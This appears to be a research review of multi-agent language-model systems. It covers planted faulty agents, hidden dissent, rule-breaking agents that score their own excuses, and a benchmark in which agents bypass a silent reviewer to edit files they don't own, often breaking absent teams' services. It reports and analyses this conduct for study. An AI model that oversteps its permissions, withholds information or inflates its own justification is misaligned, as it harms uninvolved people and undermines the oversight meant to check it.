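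| Both, in an adjusted tone | 50% | 6 of 35 |

The scores are consistent with a set of about 100 questions. If the set was that size, the 14-point gain from the full design is about twice its standard error, so the gain is probably real but could be much smaller than 14 points. The five-point gain from adjusting the tone could easily be chance. The moderator also rated the questions differently in each run, so the silence figures compare different sets of cases.

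The experiment did not test a team with one more ordinary specialist in place of the dissenter, so part of the gain may come from having another agent check the work. For comparison, GPT-4o answering alone scored 32 per cent, and the most common of several GPT-4o answers scored 37. AFlow, which searches automatically for a good workflow, scored 48 without an appointed dissenter. On medical questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, AFlow scored 38.4 per cent and the team with the dissenter scored 28.8. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simpler questions that leave a team little to discuss.

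Their largest claim is an average gain of 12.7 points over the best earlier model, DeepSeek-R1, across nine sets of questions. But the agents in that test ran on a different model, o3-mini. The team averaged 45.2 per cent and o3-mini alone averaged 28.0 per cent, a gap that combines the effects of the dissenter and of working as a team.

The evidence that silent agreement causes errors is also weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues report that it preceded 61.9 per cent of MedAgents' wrong answers on MedQA, but it preceded 64 per cent of all MedAgents' answers, so it was no more common when the team was wrong. In MDAgents it was somewhat more common when the team was wrong, preceding 68.1 per cent of wrong answers and 61 per cent of all answers.

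### When planted errors raise a team's score

The Catfish Agent tries to be right, whereas Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested agents that are wrong on purpose. They made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, without telling the other agents. One method, AutoTransform, rewrites the agent's instructions so that it makes errors that are hard to notice. The other, AutoInject, instead alters the agent's messages before the other agents receive them, by default corrupting a fifth of the lines in each. The tasks were writing code, solving trick arithmetic problems, translating sentences and judging which of two texts was better.

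The faulty agents usually lowered scores. The average drop was 23.7 points in systems where agents pass work down a line, 10.5 where they talk as equals, and 5.5 where one agent oversees others. Among tasks, the drop was largest for code, at 22.6 points, and smallest for translation, at 4.7.

In some cases the errors helped. Scores rose in ten of the 36 combinations of system, task and model with AutoInject, and in one of the 36 with AutoTransform. Five of the ten AutoInject gains involved MAD, a system in which two agents debate and a third judges. The largest gain was 12.1 per cent, for MAD with GPT-3.5 on judging texts. With GPT-4o the largest was 4.2 per cent, for MAD on code. Eight of the ten gains were in translation or judging texts, where the errors did the least damage. The text-judging test had only 80 items, so a few lucky answers could produce a small rise.

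Huang and colleagues give two explanations. First, an obvious error prompts agents to recheck the work. In one example, an agent had written a Fibonacci function that returned the wrong value for the first number, and AutoInject added another mistake just below. A second agent noticed the added mistake and asked for a correction, without mentioning the original one. The first agent fixed both when it rewrote the code. Second, debaters built on the same model can keep repeating the same arguments until a large error interrupts them.

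A test with different kinds of errors partly supports the first explanation. Syntax errors, which make code invalid, are easier to notice than errors in what valid code does. Planting syntax errors raised MAD's score on 164 programming problems from 62.2 to 67.1 per cent, a gain of about eight problems, while the less visible errors lowered it to 53.7 per cent. But syntax errors cut the score of another system, SPP, from 65.2 to 28.7 per cent. An obvious error therefore helps only if the rest of the team corrects it. MAD's judge writes the final result, so the team doesn't depend on the faulty agent to repair its own work.

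A designer can also build in checks directly. Huang and colleagues told every agent to challenge the work it received and added an inspector to check all messages. In Self-collaboration, a coding system with three agents, these two measures raised the score of a team with a faulty coder from 43.3 to 75.0 per cent, close to the 76.2 per cent of a team with no faulty agent. Like a positive λ, the measures mainly protect against a faulty agent, but they didn't lower the score in teams without one. Those teams gained only 0.6 points in Self-collaboration and 1.6 in Camel, a system with two agents.

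### Whether discussion adds anything to a vote

Language-model agents can also be wrong without anyone planting an error, and researchers disagree about whether discussion corrects them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes one theoretical result showing that debate converges on the truth if it starts from a correct seed, and another showing that when identical agents all exchange information equally, their expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round. According to *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), a NeurIPS 2025 paper separated the effect of debate from that of majority voting and found that voting alone produced most of the gain.

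*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents gain from seeing each other's answers. Five GPT-4o agents received questions on which they disagreed. In 37 per cent of cases, an agent changed its answer when asked to reflect alone, so a change of answer in a debate is weak evidence that another agent caused it. Among the agents that kept their answers when reflecting alone, 29.3 per cent adopted another agent's answer after seeing it. Sharing full reasoning made individual agents more accurate, but the majority vote was no more accurate than after reflection alone, and the discussion used 57 per cent more tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

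Hao and colleagues then made the agents less open to influence, regardless of which answers were right. This blocked good changes as well as bad ones, and they detected no gain in accuracy. Similarly, when a designer raises λ in a network with no stuck agent, the agents give up useful information even though there is no persistent source of error to protect them from.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a model of when speaking up can rescue a team that is mostly wrong. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability *c*. If it hides its view, it comes to adopt the majority's answer with probability *a*. Visible disagreement makes agents reconsider, and γ measures how strongly that favours the right answer. A small correct minority grows if

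(1 − *c*)γ > *ca*

or equivalently if *c* is below the critical rate *c** = γ/(γ + *a*). Take γ = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, values that Mansuri and colleagues use as an illustration. The critical rate is then about 0.55. If agents hide their dissent 40 per cent of the time, the left side is 0.36 and the right side 0.20, so the correct view spreads. At 70 per cent the two sides are 0.18 and 0.35, and it dies out. If agents are as likely to reach the wrong answer as the right one when they reconsider, γ is zero and voicing dissent can't rescue the team.

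They estimated these rates for nine language models on puzzles where each agent holds a private clue and only the pooled clues reveal the answer. The further *c* exceeded the critical rate, the less discussion helped. Telling agents to answer honestly made them hide less and increased the gain, while telling them to value cohesion had the opposite effect. The pattern also appeared in two of three other problem sets. In the third, reconsidering, on balance, led agents away from the right answer, so the critical rate was zero.

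These experiments tested honest dissent, not an agent appointed to object, but they suggest where an appointed dissenter might be useful. When Mansuri and colleagues forced four models to hide all dissent, the gain from discussion nearly vanished. Making the models voice all their dissent raised the gain only for GPT-4o-mini, which had often said one thing in public and another in private. The other three already said in public what they answered in private, so they had little dissent left to reveal.

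Models that reason at length before answering voiced disagreement more often but also adopted the majority's answer more readily, and they gained more from discussion when their reasoning was switched off. They also tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold those that pointed to the correct one. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive clues and gained more from discussion. An appointed dissenter can't supply a clue that another agent withholds, though asking the right question might get that agent to share it.

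## Breaking a rule that does not fit the case

An appointed dissenter challenges its team's answer without changing the rules it works under. Agents can also have reason to break a rule, because designers write rules before they know every case the rules will cover. The warehouse rule that robots return each tool to its storage area is meant to let other robots find the tools. If a burst pipe floods the storage area, a robot that follows the rule puts the tools where no other robot can reach them.

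Designers also tend to state the objective and the rule in different terms. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* that norms are hard to design when the two are not directly linked. A city council may want fewer stationary cars, but it can only regulate what individual drivers do, such as how fast they go. Whether a speed limit achieves this objective depends on how full the road is and how everyone else drives.

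A designer can let agents break the rule but penalize them for it, adjust the penalty as records accumulate, or ask each agent to judge whether the rule should apply.

### A contract with a price for leaving

When programs negotiate for different owners, a contract traditionally binds both sides whatever happens later. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, give three reasons why writing exceptions into the contract often fails. The owners may not know every event that could matter, or may find it too much work to program them all. The value of a contract can also depend on combinations of events, and 20 events that may or may not happen have more than a million combinations. Finally, if only one side can observe an event, that side may lie about it when the truth would cost it money.

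Their alternative, the *leveled commitment contract*, sets a price for the job and a penalty for each side. It lists no exceptions, because either side may leave for any reason by paying its penalty to the other. Leaving deviates from the agreement to do the job, but the contract permits it.

In their main example, a contractor agent needs a task done and a contractee agent can do it. Each may later receive a better offer from someone else. The contractor's best outside offer will cost it between 0 and 100, and the contractee's will pay it between 0 and 110, with every value in each range equally likely. Waiting for these offers would cost the contractor 50 on average and earn the contractee 55. The two cannot agree on a binding contract, because the contractor would refuse any price above 50 and the contractee any price below 55.

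Suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty for leaving of 30 for the contractor and 20 for the contractee. When the outside offers arrive, each agent sees only its own, and the contractee must say first whether it is leaving. If the contractee stays, the contractor leaves only when its outside offer plus 30 is less than 52.5. The probability of such an offer, one below 22.5, is 22.5 per cent.

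At first sight, the contractee should leave whenever its outside offer exceeds 72.5, the price plus its penalty. But if it stays, the contractor may leave instead and pay it 30. A contractee with an outside offer of *b* gets *b* − 20 by leaving and, on average,

0.225(*b* + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5

by staying. The two are equal when *b* is about 87.0, so the contractee stays unless its offer is higher than that. Even with this strategic behaviour, the contract costs the contractor only 45.8 on average and earns the contractee 61.7, so both do better than by waiting for outside offers.

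The strategic behaviour still wastes some value. Suppose the contractee has an offer of 80 and the contractor one of 60. Both stay, and the contractor pays the contractee 52.5. If the contractee had left and paid the penalty of 20, it would have received a net 80 − 20 = 60, and the contractor would have paid a net 60 − 20 = 40. Both are worse off because the contractee stayed in the hope that the contractor would leave and pay the penalty instead.

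Leaving can also make the two parties worse off overall. If the contractee has an offer of 90 and the contractor has one of 95, the contractee gains 17.5 by leaving. The contractor then has to pay 95 elsewhere and is 22.5 worse off, even after receiving the penalty.

To measure these losses, let *J* be what the contractee earns minus what the contractor pays. Waiting for outside offers gives an average *J* of 5, and the contract raises it to 15.9. The average would be 17.8 if the contractee left whenever its offer beat 72.5, and 20.2 if the two parted exactly when the contractee's outside offer was higher than the contractor's. Holding out therefore lowers the average by about 1.9, much less than the 10.9 that the contract adds.

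If both agents must declare at the same moment whether they are leaving the contract, each turns down some offers it would otherwise leave for. With penalties of 26.25 for the contractor and 30 for the contractee, Sandholm and Lesser calculate that the contractor leaves only for an offer below 20.50 instead of 26.25, and the contractee only for one above 90.24 instead of 82.5. Both still do better than they would without a contract.

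Flexibility does not help in every setting. Sandholm and Lesser illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players in separate rooms each press a button marked "cooperate" or "defect". They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get a total of 2. If the buttons had no labels, the players would have to press at random and would get an average total of 4.5. Agents that can act on more information may therefore do worse as a group.

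Leveled contracts avoid this result if the designer chooses the penalties well. When outside offers have upper and lower limits, high enough penalties make a leveled contract binding, so the best leveled contract is never worse than the best binding one. Sandholm and Lesser prove that the best leveled contract is better for both sides if, for instance, the contractor's outside offer has some chance of falling below the contractee's average outside offer.

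However, the penalties go only to the two parties. Any other agent waiting for the finished task receives nothing for the delay.

### Setting fines from a record of violations

The designer may not know in advance how large a penalty should be. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) presents a method that adjusts the penalty while the system runs. The method uses records of whether the objective is better served when agents obey a norm or when they violate it.

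They tested the method on simulated cars driving round a two-lane ring road with a speed limit. The fine for speeding could be set to 0, 1, 2 or 3 separately for each of four situations: 40 or 100 cars on the road, with or without an obstacle. The system objective was for a lap to take less than 2.5 times as long as on a free road and for fewer than 10 per cent of cars to be stationary.

The fine controls how many drivers speed. Three types of driver want to go fast and will pay up to 0, 1 or 2 to do so, while a fourth, cautious type prefers to drive slowly. If the types are equally common, up to 75 per cent of drivers will speed when the fine is 0, 50 per cent when it is 1, 25 per cent when it is 2, and none when it is 3.

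The method repeats four steps:

1. Enforce the present fines, and record in each situation how often drivers speed and how often traffic meets the objective.
2. Estimate from these records the probability of meeting the objective when drivers obey and when they speed. Dell'Anna and colleagues store these estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables with a table of probabilities for each.
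3. If the overall probability is below a target, calculate how much the rate of speeding would have to change to reach it.
4. Choose the fine that should come closest to producing that change.

Suppose that under a fine of 2, drivers speed 10 per cent of the time, and that traffic meets the objective with probability 0.6 when they obey and 0.9 when they speed. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63. Each extra percentage point of speeding adds 0.003, so to reach a target of 0.75, speeding must rise by 40 points to 50 per cent. The method therefore lowers the fine to 1, which up to half of an even mix of drivers will pay.

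Dell'Anna and colleagues call this method "sensitivity". They also tried a simpler one, "synergy", which determines only whether speeding should rise or fall and moves to the nearest fine it has not yet tried. They ran both with two speed limits and three mixes of drivers, starting from each of the 256 possible combinations of fines. Sensitivity took 4.98 steps on average to find a combination that met the target, and synergy took 14.73. Three search methods that ignored the records averaged 92.39 steps, but one very slow method raised that average, and the best of the three took 31.48.

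One set-up shows why the size of the change matters. Three quarters of the drivers were cautious, and the limit was 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h). Only ten of the 256 combinations met the target. In all ten, drivers broke the limit 9 to 17 per cent of the time when the road held 40 cars and an obstacle, and at least occasionally when there was no obstacle. Full compliance missed the target, and so did too much speeding. The Sensitivity method took 14.13 steps on average to find a solution, while Synergy took 50.00, more than the best method that ignored the records.

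The records contain only a correlation between speeding and good traffic. Nobody can speed in a jam, so obedience will coincide with stationary cars even if it didn't cause the jam. Keeping separate records for each traffic density and for obstacles removes part of this confusion, and a mistaken guess becomes apparent when the new fine fails to help. On a real road, though, drivers would suffer the effects of each failed trial. The method also assumes that the system detects every violation and knows what each type of driver will pay. Neither part of the objective includes crashes, which were the main harm from disobedience at Abramson and colleagues' crossing.

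Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2020), in *Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems*, extend the approach to several norms at once, such as a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. One of their strategies compares all four combinations of obeying and violating the two norms, and might lead to enforcing the distance more strictly and the speed limit less strictly. They also acknowledge that sometimes the norm itself has to change, not just the fines.

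In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues investigate how to use such records to write and revise the prohibitions themselves. In their 2021 paper, Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that finding a minimal revision is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast on every large case.

### Letting the agent judge the case

Anyone willing to pay a fine can break the rule, whatever their reason. On the ring road, a fine of 2 would stop a driver who had an emergency but no money for fines, while a driver who simply enjoyed speed could pay it and go fast. An agent that can see the emergency could take it into account. In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) built language-model agents that decide in each case whether to break a rule. The agents are characters in a simulated town, each with a written personality, a memory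 and plans for the day.

PAVE stands for Perception, Assessment, Verdict and Emulation, the four stages of a decision. During Perception, the model lists what the agent can see, including the distance and severity of any hazard, the behaviour of other agents, and any officer nearby. During Assessment, it gives five scores from 1 to 100:

- **Risk:** how likely the agent is to face punishment, which depends mainly on how close an officer is.
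- **Empirical expectation:** the share of nearby agents who are obeying the rule.
- **Normative expectation:** how strongly the agent believes that others think it ought to obey.
- **Benefit:** how much the agent would gain by breaking the rule.
- **Legitimacy:** how well the situation justifies breaking it.

A violation gets a high legitimacy score only if obeying the rule threatens real harm (necessity), the violation is the smallest that would avoid that harm (proportionality), and no lawful action would lead to the same outcome (absence of alternatives).

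The Verdict stage compares the legitimacy score with a threshold that the model derived from the agent's personality at the start. If the score is below the threshold, the agent must comply, regardless of the other four scores. Otherwise, the decision depends on those four scores, and the agent may still comply. In the Emulation stage, the agent acts and breaks only the rule in question. Nearby agents see what it does and could imitate it.

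One agent, a careful scientist called Carlos Cooper, has a threshold of 65 for breaking rules. His legitimacy score is 8 before a fire breaks out in a café. When the fire is two tiles away on the map, his score is 91, and he crosses against a red light and goes the wrong way along a one-way street. At 12 tiles his score has fallen to 68, and he still ignores the one-way rule. At 15 tiles it is 42, so he obeys the rules again. With the same scores, a pharmacist with a threshold of 70 would have had to obey at 12 tiles, while a fashion designer with a threshold of 40 could still have broken the rules at 15.

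Yehia and colleagues tested the agents in three traffic scenarios. In the first, eight agents have to escape the café fire through a junction with a red light. The second adds two traffic officers, one of whom orders agents to hold back. The third has no fire, and two commuters who are 15 minutes late for a meeting see two scripted jaywalkers cross against the light. The table also gives results for ordinary agents, which have memory and plans but none of the PAVE stages.

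| Model | Broke a rule to escape the fire | Broke an unrelated rule during the fire | Obeyed the officer | Jaywalked when late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 2% | 94% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 2% | 91% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74% | 3% | 86% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 6% | 71% | 10% |
| Ordinary agents with GPT-4o | 12% | 31% | 16% | 58% |

Two bystanders, too far away to see the fire, broke no rules. With GPT-4o, the agents who fled were obeying the rules again within about 42 simulated seconds of leaving the fire's range. The differences among the three larger models are small compared with the margins of error, but GPT-4o mini did clearly worse. All four models date from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

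Most ordinary agents failed to flee the café fire, and some queued at the red light while it burned, because they hardly registered it. Their program gives its highest ratings to rare social events, such as a break-up or a college acceptance. Converted to a 100-point scale, their average rating of the fire was 29, compared with 87 for its severity in PAVE.

To isolate the effect of the threshold, Yehia and colleagues removed it and kept the five scores. Agents with GPT-4o still broke rules to escape the fire 86 per cent of the time, about as often as before. But the late commuters jaywalked 39 per cent of the time, up from 4 per cent, and violations of unrelated rules during the fire rose from 2 to 21 per cent. Obedience to officers fell from 94 to 78 per cent. The threshold therefore mainly prevents unjustified violations, while agents are able to break a rule in an emergency because they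 notice the emergency.

Thirty people also rated how reasonable each step looked in excerpts from the runs. They gave PAVE an average of 5.78 out of 7 and the ordinary agents 3.42, though plausible reasoning can still lead to the wrong decision.

### Disobeying a person in charge

In the second scenario, obeying an officer counts as a success even when the fire justifies crossing. In one run, the fashion designer's legitimacy score was 78 as she approached a junction, far above her threshold of 40. Her reason for crossing remained as good as before, but she stopped when an officer was four tiles away, before receiving any order, because the higher chance of punishment had raised her risk score.

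Guide dogs learn to disobey unsafe commands. If the owner tells the dog to cross when a car is coming, the dog stays where it is. Trainers call this *intelligent disobedience* because the dog serves its owner's purpose by refusing the command. A PAVE agent, by contrast, may override a written rule, but it is designed to favour deferring to the person in charge.

Deferring to the officer makes sense if the officer knows something the agent doesn't, such as that a fire engine is about to come through the junction, but it is dangerous if the officer hasn't seen the fire. Yehia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test conflicting authorities or disputed emergencies, so the experiments don't show whether the agents could tell a sound order from a mistaken one.

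### When the rule-breaker scores its own excuse

One weakness of PAVE is that the model that plays the agent also judges whether the agent has a good excuse. It describes the hazard, scores the legitimacy, sets the threshold and decides whether to break the rule. The prompt even tells the model to compare the score with the threshold, instead of leaving that to ordinary code. The model could therefore let the agent cross by overstating the danger. One of the late commuters, an impulsive musician, has a threshold of 45. If the model gave his lateness a legitimacy score of 14, as it did for Cooper, exaggerating by 31 points would be enough to let him cross.

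The design offers some protection against this. The prompt for the legitimacy score leaves out the benefit score and the behaviour of other agents, so neither can influence the score directly. The test without a threshold is also reassuring, because the agents jaywalked much more often in it. If the model had raised the legitimacy score whenever that was needed to allow crossing, removing the threshold would have made little difference.

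But the test was easy. The legitimacy prompt contains worked examples, including a score of 92 for a fire two tiles away and 12 for time pressure, and an instruction that neither time pressure nor the behaviour of others justifies a violation. In the published runs, Cooper's score is 91 for a fire two tiles away and 12 to 14 for being late. The scenarios therefore mainly show that models can apply answers they have been shown, and are weak evidence of how the models would score a broken traffic light or a medical emergency.

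The model also has little information for judging whether a lawful alternative exists. Agents learn the streets before the scenarios begin, but the published legitimacy prompt includes only the hazards, the agent's rules and description, and the rule at stake. Without a map or a list of routes, the model may wrongly conclude that no lawful route is available.

The peer-pressure scenario has a separate flaw. The prompts define the empirical expectation as the share of neighbours who obey, and tell the model that a high value favours obeying. Yet in the published run, Cooper's score rises from 50 to 75 as the two jaywalkers cross, when it should have fallen. If this happened in every run, the score favoured obeying, and the threshold had less pressure to counteract than Yehia and colleagues suppose.

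A designer could have ordinary code, rather than the model, compare the score with the threshold. This would stop the model from ignoring the threshold, but not from inflating the score. A stronger safeguard would be to have a separate model score the excuse, using sensor readings that the agent can't alter. That takes time, which an agent next to a fire may not have. The same conflict of interest arises when an agent decides for itself whether a favour to another agent is safe.

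### The objection that the rule was simply bad

A sceptic can object to all these examples that if breaking a rule gave a better result, the designer should have written a rule that required what the rule-breaker did. On this view, the deviation has no value of its own and only shows that the rule was bad.

The ring road results offer some support for this view. Under the limit of 3 metres per second, traffic with mostly cautious drivers met the target only when some drivers exceeded it. Under a limit of 8 metres per second, the best fines for a road with 40 cars and an obstacle made every driver obey. Breaking the lower limit may therefore have helped only because that limit was too low. The same criticism applies to PAVE's fire scenario, since a rule to stop at red lights unless a fire is close would have produced most of the same behaviour.

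One reply is that designers can't list every exception. A clause about fires doesn't cover a gas leak or a flood, and the three problems that Sandholm and Lesser found with exceptions in contracts apply to rules in general. The sceptic can answer that "leave if you pay 20" is itself a rule, and so is "break the rule if breaking it is necessary and proportionate and you have no alternative".

That is true, but if such broad permissions count as rules, the objection can never fail, because some rule would permit any helpful act. They are also harder to check than a rule to stop at red lights, because anyone can see whether a pedestrian stopped, while deciding whether crossing was necessary takes judgement. A designer who writes such a permission gives up some control over what agents do and has to rely on their judgement or, under a leveled contract, on what leaving is worth to them.

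Another reply is that some benefits exist only while most agents comply. An ambulance can run a red light because other drivers obey the rules and make way for it. If every driver treated an errand as an emergency, the ambulance would get stuck with the rest. In the set-up with mostly cautious drivers, a rate of 9 to 17 per cent is equivalent to about four to six of the 40 cars always speeding, so telling everyone to speed would have missed the target. Leveled contracts also need a fair amount of compliance. In the example with a price of 52.5, the two sides keep the contract about 61 per cent of the time. If one side were certain to leave, the contract would be worth no more than having none.

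The sceptic can respond that the designer could license five of the 40 cars to exceed the limit, just as the law exempts ambulances. A better rule may therefore still exist, but the reply shows that it can't give everyone the same instruction. This matters to a designer who sees one agent succeed by breaking a rule and considers telling the others to copy it, because *B* may be positive if one agent deviates and negative if they all do.

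The objection is most convincing when the same violation keeps helping in the same circumstances, because the designer can use the records to write an exception. It is least convincing the first time a case arises, because the records contain nothing like it and the agent has to decide whether to obey before the designer can write an exception.

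## Language-model agents that help each other outside the agreed procedure

An agent may also leave the agreed procedure to help another agent that is stuck. *The Helpful Agent Problem*, by Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, studies this. In its example, two programming agents, Alice and Bob, have separate tasks in the same codebase. Alice's task needs a change to a settings file that Bob owns and Alice can't edit. The procedure is to send the change to a reviewer, who makes it if it won't damage anyone else's work. When the reviewer stops answering, Bob, who can still edit the file, makes the change for Alice. This breaks a service that belongs to Dave, who took no part in the exchange.

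Every edit here respects the file permissions, but nobody has checked the change on Dave's behalf. Choudhury and colleagues call this the "helpful agent problem". They call an action like Bob's a *favour*, meaning an unreviewed change that one agent makes outside the agreed procedure and that another agent's task needs.

### Safe and harmful favours

Let *T*(Alice) be the set of things that Alice's task requires changing, *T*(Bob) the same for Bob's task, and *W* the set of things that an edit by Bob changes. If nobody has reviewed the edit, it is a favour to Alice when

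*W* ∩ (*T*(Alice) ∖ *T*(Bob)) ≠ ∅

The edit changes at least one thing that Alice's task needs changed and Bob's doesn't, but it need not be the exact edit Alice wanted. A favour is solicited if Alice asked Bob directly, volunteered if Bob acted on a request addressed to the reviewer, and spontaneous if Bob acted without any request. A favour is harmful if it leaves anyone other than Alice worse off.

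Suppose the shared file lists the message channels as email, push and SMS, in that order, and Alice's task needs a fourth channel, chat. An absent team runs an alerting service that refers to each channel by its position in the list. If Bob puts chat first, alerts meant for email go to chat. Putting it last lets both Alice's task and the alerting service work.

Choudhury and colleagues classify each opportunity for a favour by what the owner could do:

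- **Benign:** every possible favour is safe, for instance because no other service uses the list.
- **Avoidable:** both safe and harmful favours are possible, as with the alerting service.
- **Conflicting:** every possible favour is harmful. This would be the case if the alerting service crashed whenever the list had more than three entries.

Some older research treated unrequested help as something to encourage. Mohamed and Huhns, in *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, define a benevolent agent as one that helps voluntarily, intends to benefit its society, expects no immediate reward, and neither advances nor sacrifices its own goal by helping. They simulated cars that sometimes drop mattresses on a road. Moving a mattress takes a car 10 time steps, while driving round it takes 5. Journeys became much shorter on average once more than 20 per cent of cars were willing to move mattresses,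 but changed little beyond 50 per cent.

Moving a mattress can't hurt anyone in that simulation. Mohamed and Huhns also suggest that software agents could remove locks left behind by failed processes. This is riskier because a process that seems to have failed may only be slow, and removing its lock could let another program overwrite its data. Mohamed and Huhns require that help not harm the society, but an agent can apply this condition only if it knows who depends on what it is about to change.

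Computer security has a related idea, the "confused deputy". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which an agent without permission to do something asks an agent with permission to do it, and the second agent mistakes the request for a legitimate instruction. Many favours don't fit this description. In about half of the favours that Choudhury and colleagues recorded in their main experiment, the helper had received no direct request.

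### The two benchmarks

The main test, FavorBench, uses ten invented code repositories for businesses such as payments and shipping. Of the five services in every repository, the active agents own two and absent teams own the rest. One agent is the requester and the other owns the files that the requester needs. These roles stay fixed throughout a run, so the owner can't expect a favour in return. Each agent earns points only for its own task. A shared channel shows both agents all messages and review requests.

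A FavorBench run has twelve tasks. The reviewer answers during the first two and is silent for the other ten. Five of those ten are traps, in which the obvious edit breaks an absent team's service but a more careful edit would not. The other five are harmless counterparts, in which no absent service depends on the change. FavorBench therefore covers avoidable and benign opportunities but not conflicting ones, in which every possible favour would hurt someone.

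The agents can run some tests, but these still pass after a harmful edit. To detect harm, the experimenters run hidden tests of the absent teams' services. They count a favour as harmful if it makes one of these hidden tests fail and undoing it makes the test pass again.

The second benchmark adapts *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in which pairs of agents add different features to the same open-source program. In the original study, pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25 per cent of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that did both jobs. The agents sent vague or late messages and broke promises. For the adapted version, Choudhury and colleagues selected 41 pairs of features in which one agent's feature needs a change to a file that the other owns, and made the project's maintainers unavailable. This version has no absent teams, so it measures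 favours but not harm.

### How often the agents helped, and how often they did damage

Choudhury and colleagues tested four models, using the same model for both agents in every run. They ran FavorBench 50 times per model with harmless warm-up tasks and 50 times with trap warm-up tasks, in which the reviewer rejected harmful changes. At least one favour occurred in 58.8 per cent of the FavorBench runs and 95 per cent of the CooperBench runs. On FavorBench's trap tasks, 43.7 per cent of favours harmed an absent team. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for harmless warm-ups and the second for trap warm-ups.

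| Model | FavorBench tasks with a favour | Share of favours volunteered | Trap favours that did harm | CooperBench tasks with a favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 70.2%, 67.2% | 45.0%, 62.2% | 49.7%, 25.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.4%, 41.8% | 89.4%, 80.9% | 70.3%, 52.3% | 46.5% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 43.2%, 34.0% | 28.2%, 24.7% | 75.2%, 42.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5.5 | 29.0%, 29.2% | 22.1%, 26.0% | 0.0%, 1.4% | 89.0% |

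Claude almost always found the safe alternative. It also did the fewest favours on FavorBench, but the harm rate counts only the favours it did, so doing fewer doesn't explain why the rate was low. Both agents ran on Claude, so the low rate could be due to requesters that proposed careful changes or to owners that made them.

Claude did the most favours of any model on CooperBench, so a model's readiness to help in one setting doesn't reliably predict its readiness in another. The tools may explain part of the difference, since the owner in CooperBench could merge the requester's finished change with a single approval, while the owner in FavorBench had to edit the file.

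Trap warm-ups reduced the harm for the three other models, by half in GPT's case. The agents had seen the reviewer reject harmful changes only in those two tasks, and this may have alerted them to side effects. Across all FavorBench tasks, owners refused outright 1.4 per cent of the time, approved the change but did not make it 19.4 per cent of the time, and took no action 32.3 per cent of the time.

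Language models don't help in every setting. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents lost nothing by sending information that others needed, and their instructions were to maximise the group's revenue, but some models still achieved less than 20 per cent of what was possible. The GPT agents in FavorBench also helped less when they had less time. Owners did favours on 86 per cent of tasks with a limit of 15 turns per task, 43 per cent with 8 turns and none with 4. When their instructions told them to help after finishing their own work, owners did favours on 87 per cent of tasks even with 4 turns, so they had enough time to help. Mohamed and Huhns similarly programmed their benevolent cars to stop moving mattresses when the cars risked arriving late.

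### Who gains and who loses

Whether favours help the system depends on whose work *J* includes. If *J* is the number of tasks that the two active agents complete, favours clearly help. In the main experiment's 4,000 FavorBench tasks, requesters succeeded without a favour only 12 times and failed despite receiving one only 12 times, so each favour added almost exactly one completed task. Helping did little harm to the owners' own work, since they passed 98.2 per cent of their own tasks.

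The absent teams bear the losses. Suppose each harmful favour costs them *w*, measured in completed tasks. On the trap tasks, the average benefit of a favour is then

*B* = 1 − 0.437*w*

which is positive only if *w* is below about 2.3. At Gemini's highest harm rate, 75.2 per cent, the limit is about 1.3. At a harm rate of 1.4 per cent, like Claude's after trap warm-ups, it is about 71. If favours are equally common on traps and on their harmless counterparts, the limit for favours in general is about 4.6, because half the tasks carry no risk. A broken payment service could easily cost more than that.

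These limits apply only to the benchmark, because its designers chose how many traps to include and gave each one a safe alternative. They also reset the code after every task, so damage never accumulates and nobody has to repair it. Once the reviewer stops responding, it never resumes, so an agent gains nothing by waiting. The resets and the reviewer's permanent silence both make favours look better than they would in most real projects. The formula also leaves out any effect on later behaviour, although *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a single correct precedent can make models follow rules less often afterwards.

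Here, *B* compares favours with obeying a procedure that has stopped working. When the reviewer was available throughout, GPT agents did no favours in 100 tasks, and requesters succeeded on 93 per cent of them. When the reviewer was available only during the warm-up, 54 per cent of requesters succeeded on the same tasks, all through favours. A working reviewer is therefore better for requesters than favours, and it also protects the absent teams by rejecting harmful changes.

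### Rules about asking and rules about helping

Choudhury and colleagues tested several ways to reduce favours or the harm they do, always with GPT and usually with 20 runs per condition. Agents in these tests saw clearer error messages than in the main experiment. In a separate comparison, the clearer messages raised the share of tasks with a favour from 65 to 86 per cent.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Trap favours that did harm | Requesters that succeeded |
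|---|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 86% | 44.7% | 86% |
| Ask only the reviewer | 61% | 44.4% | 61% |
| Change only what your own task needs | 0% | none to count | 0% |
| Both rules | 0% | none to count | 0% |
| No shared channel | 20% | 33.3% | 20% |

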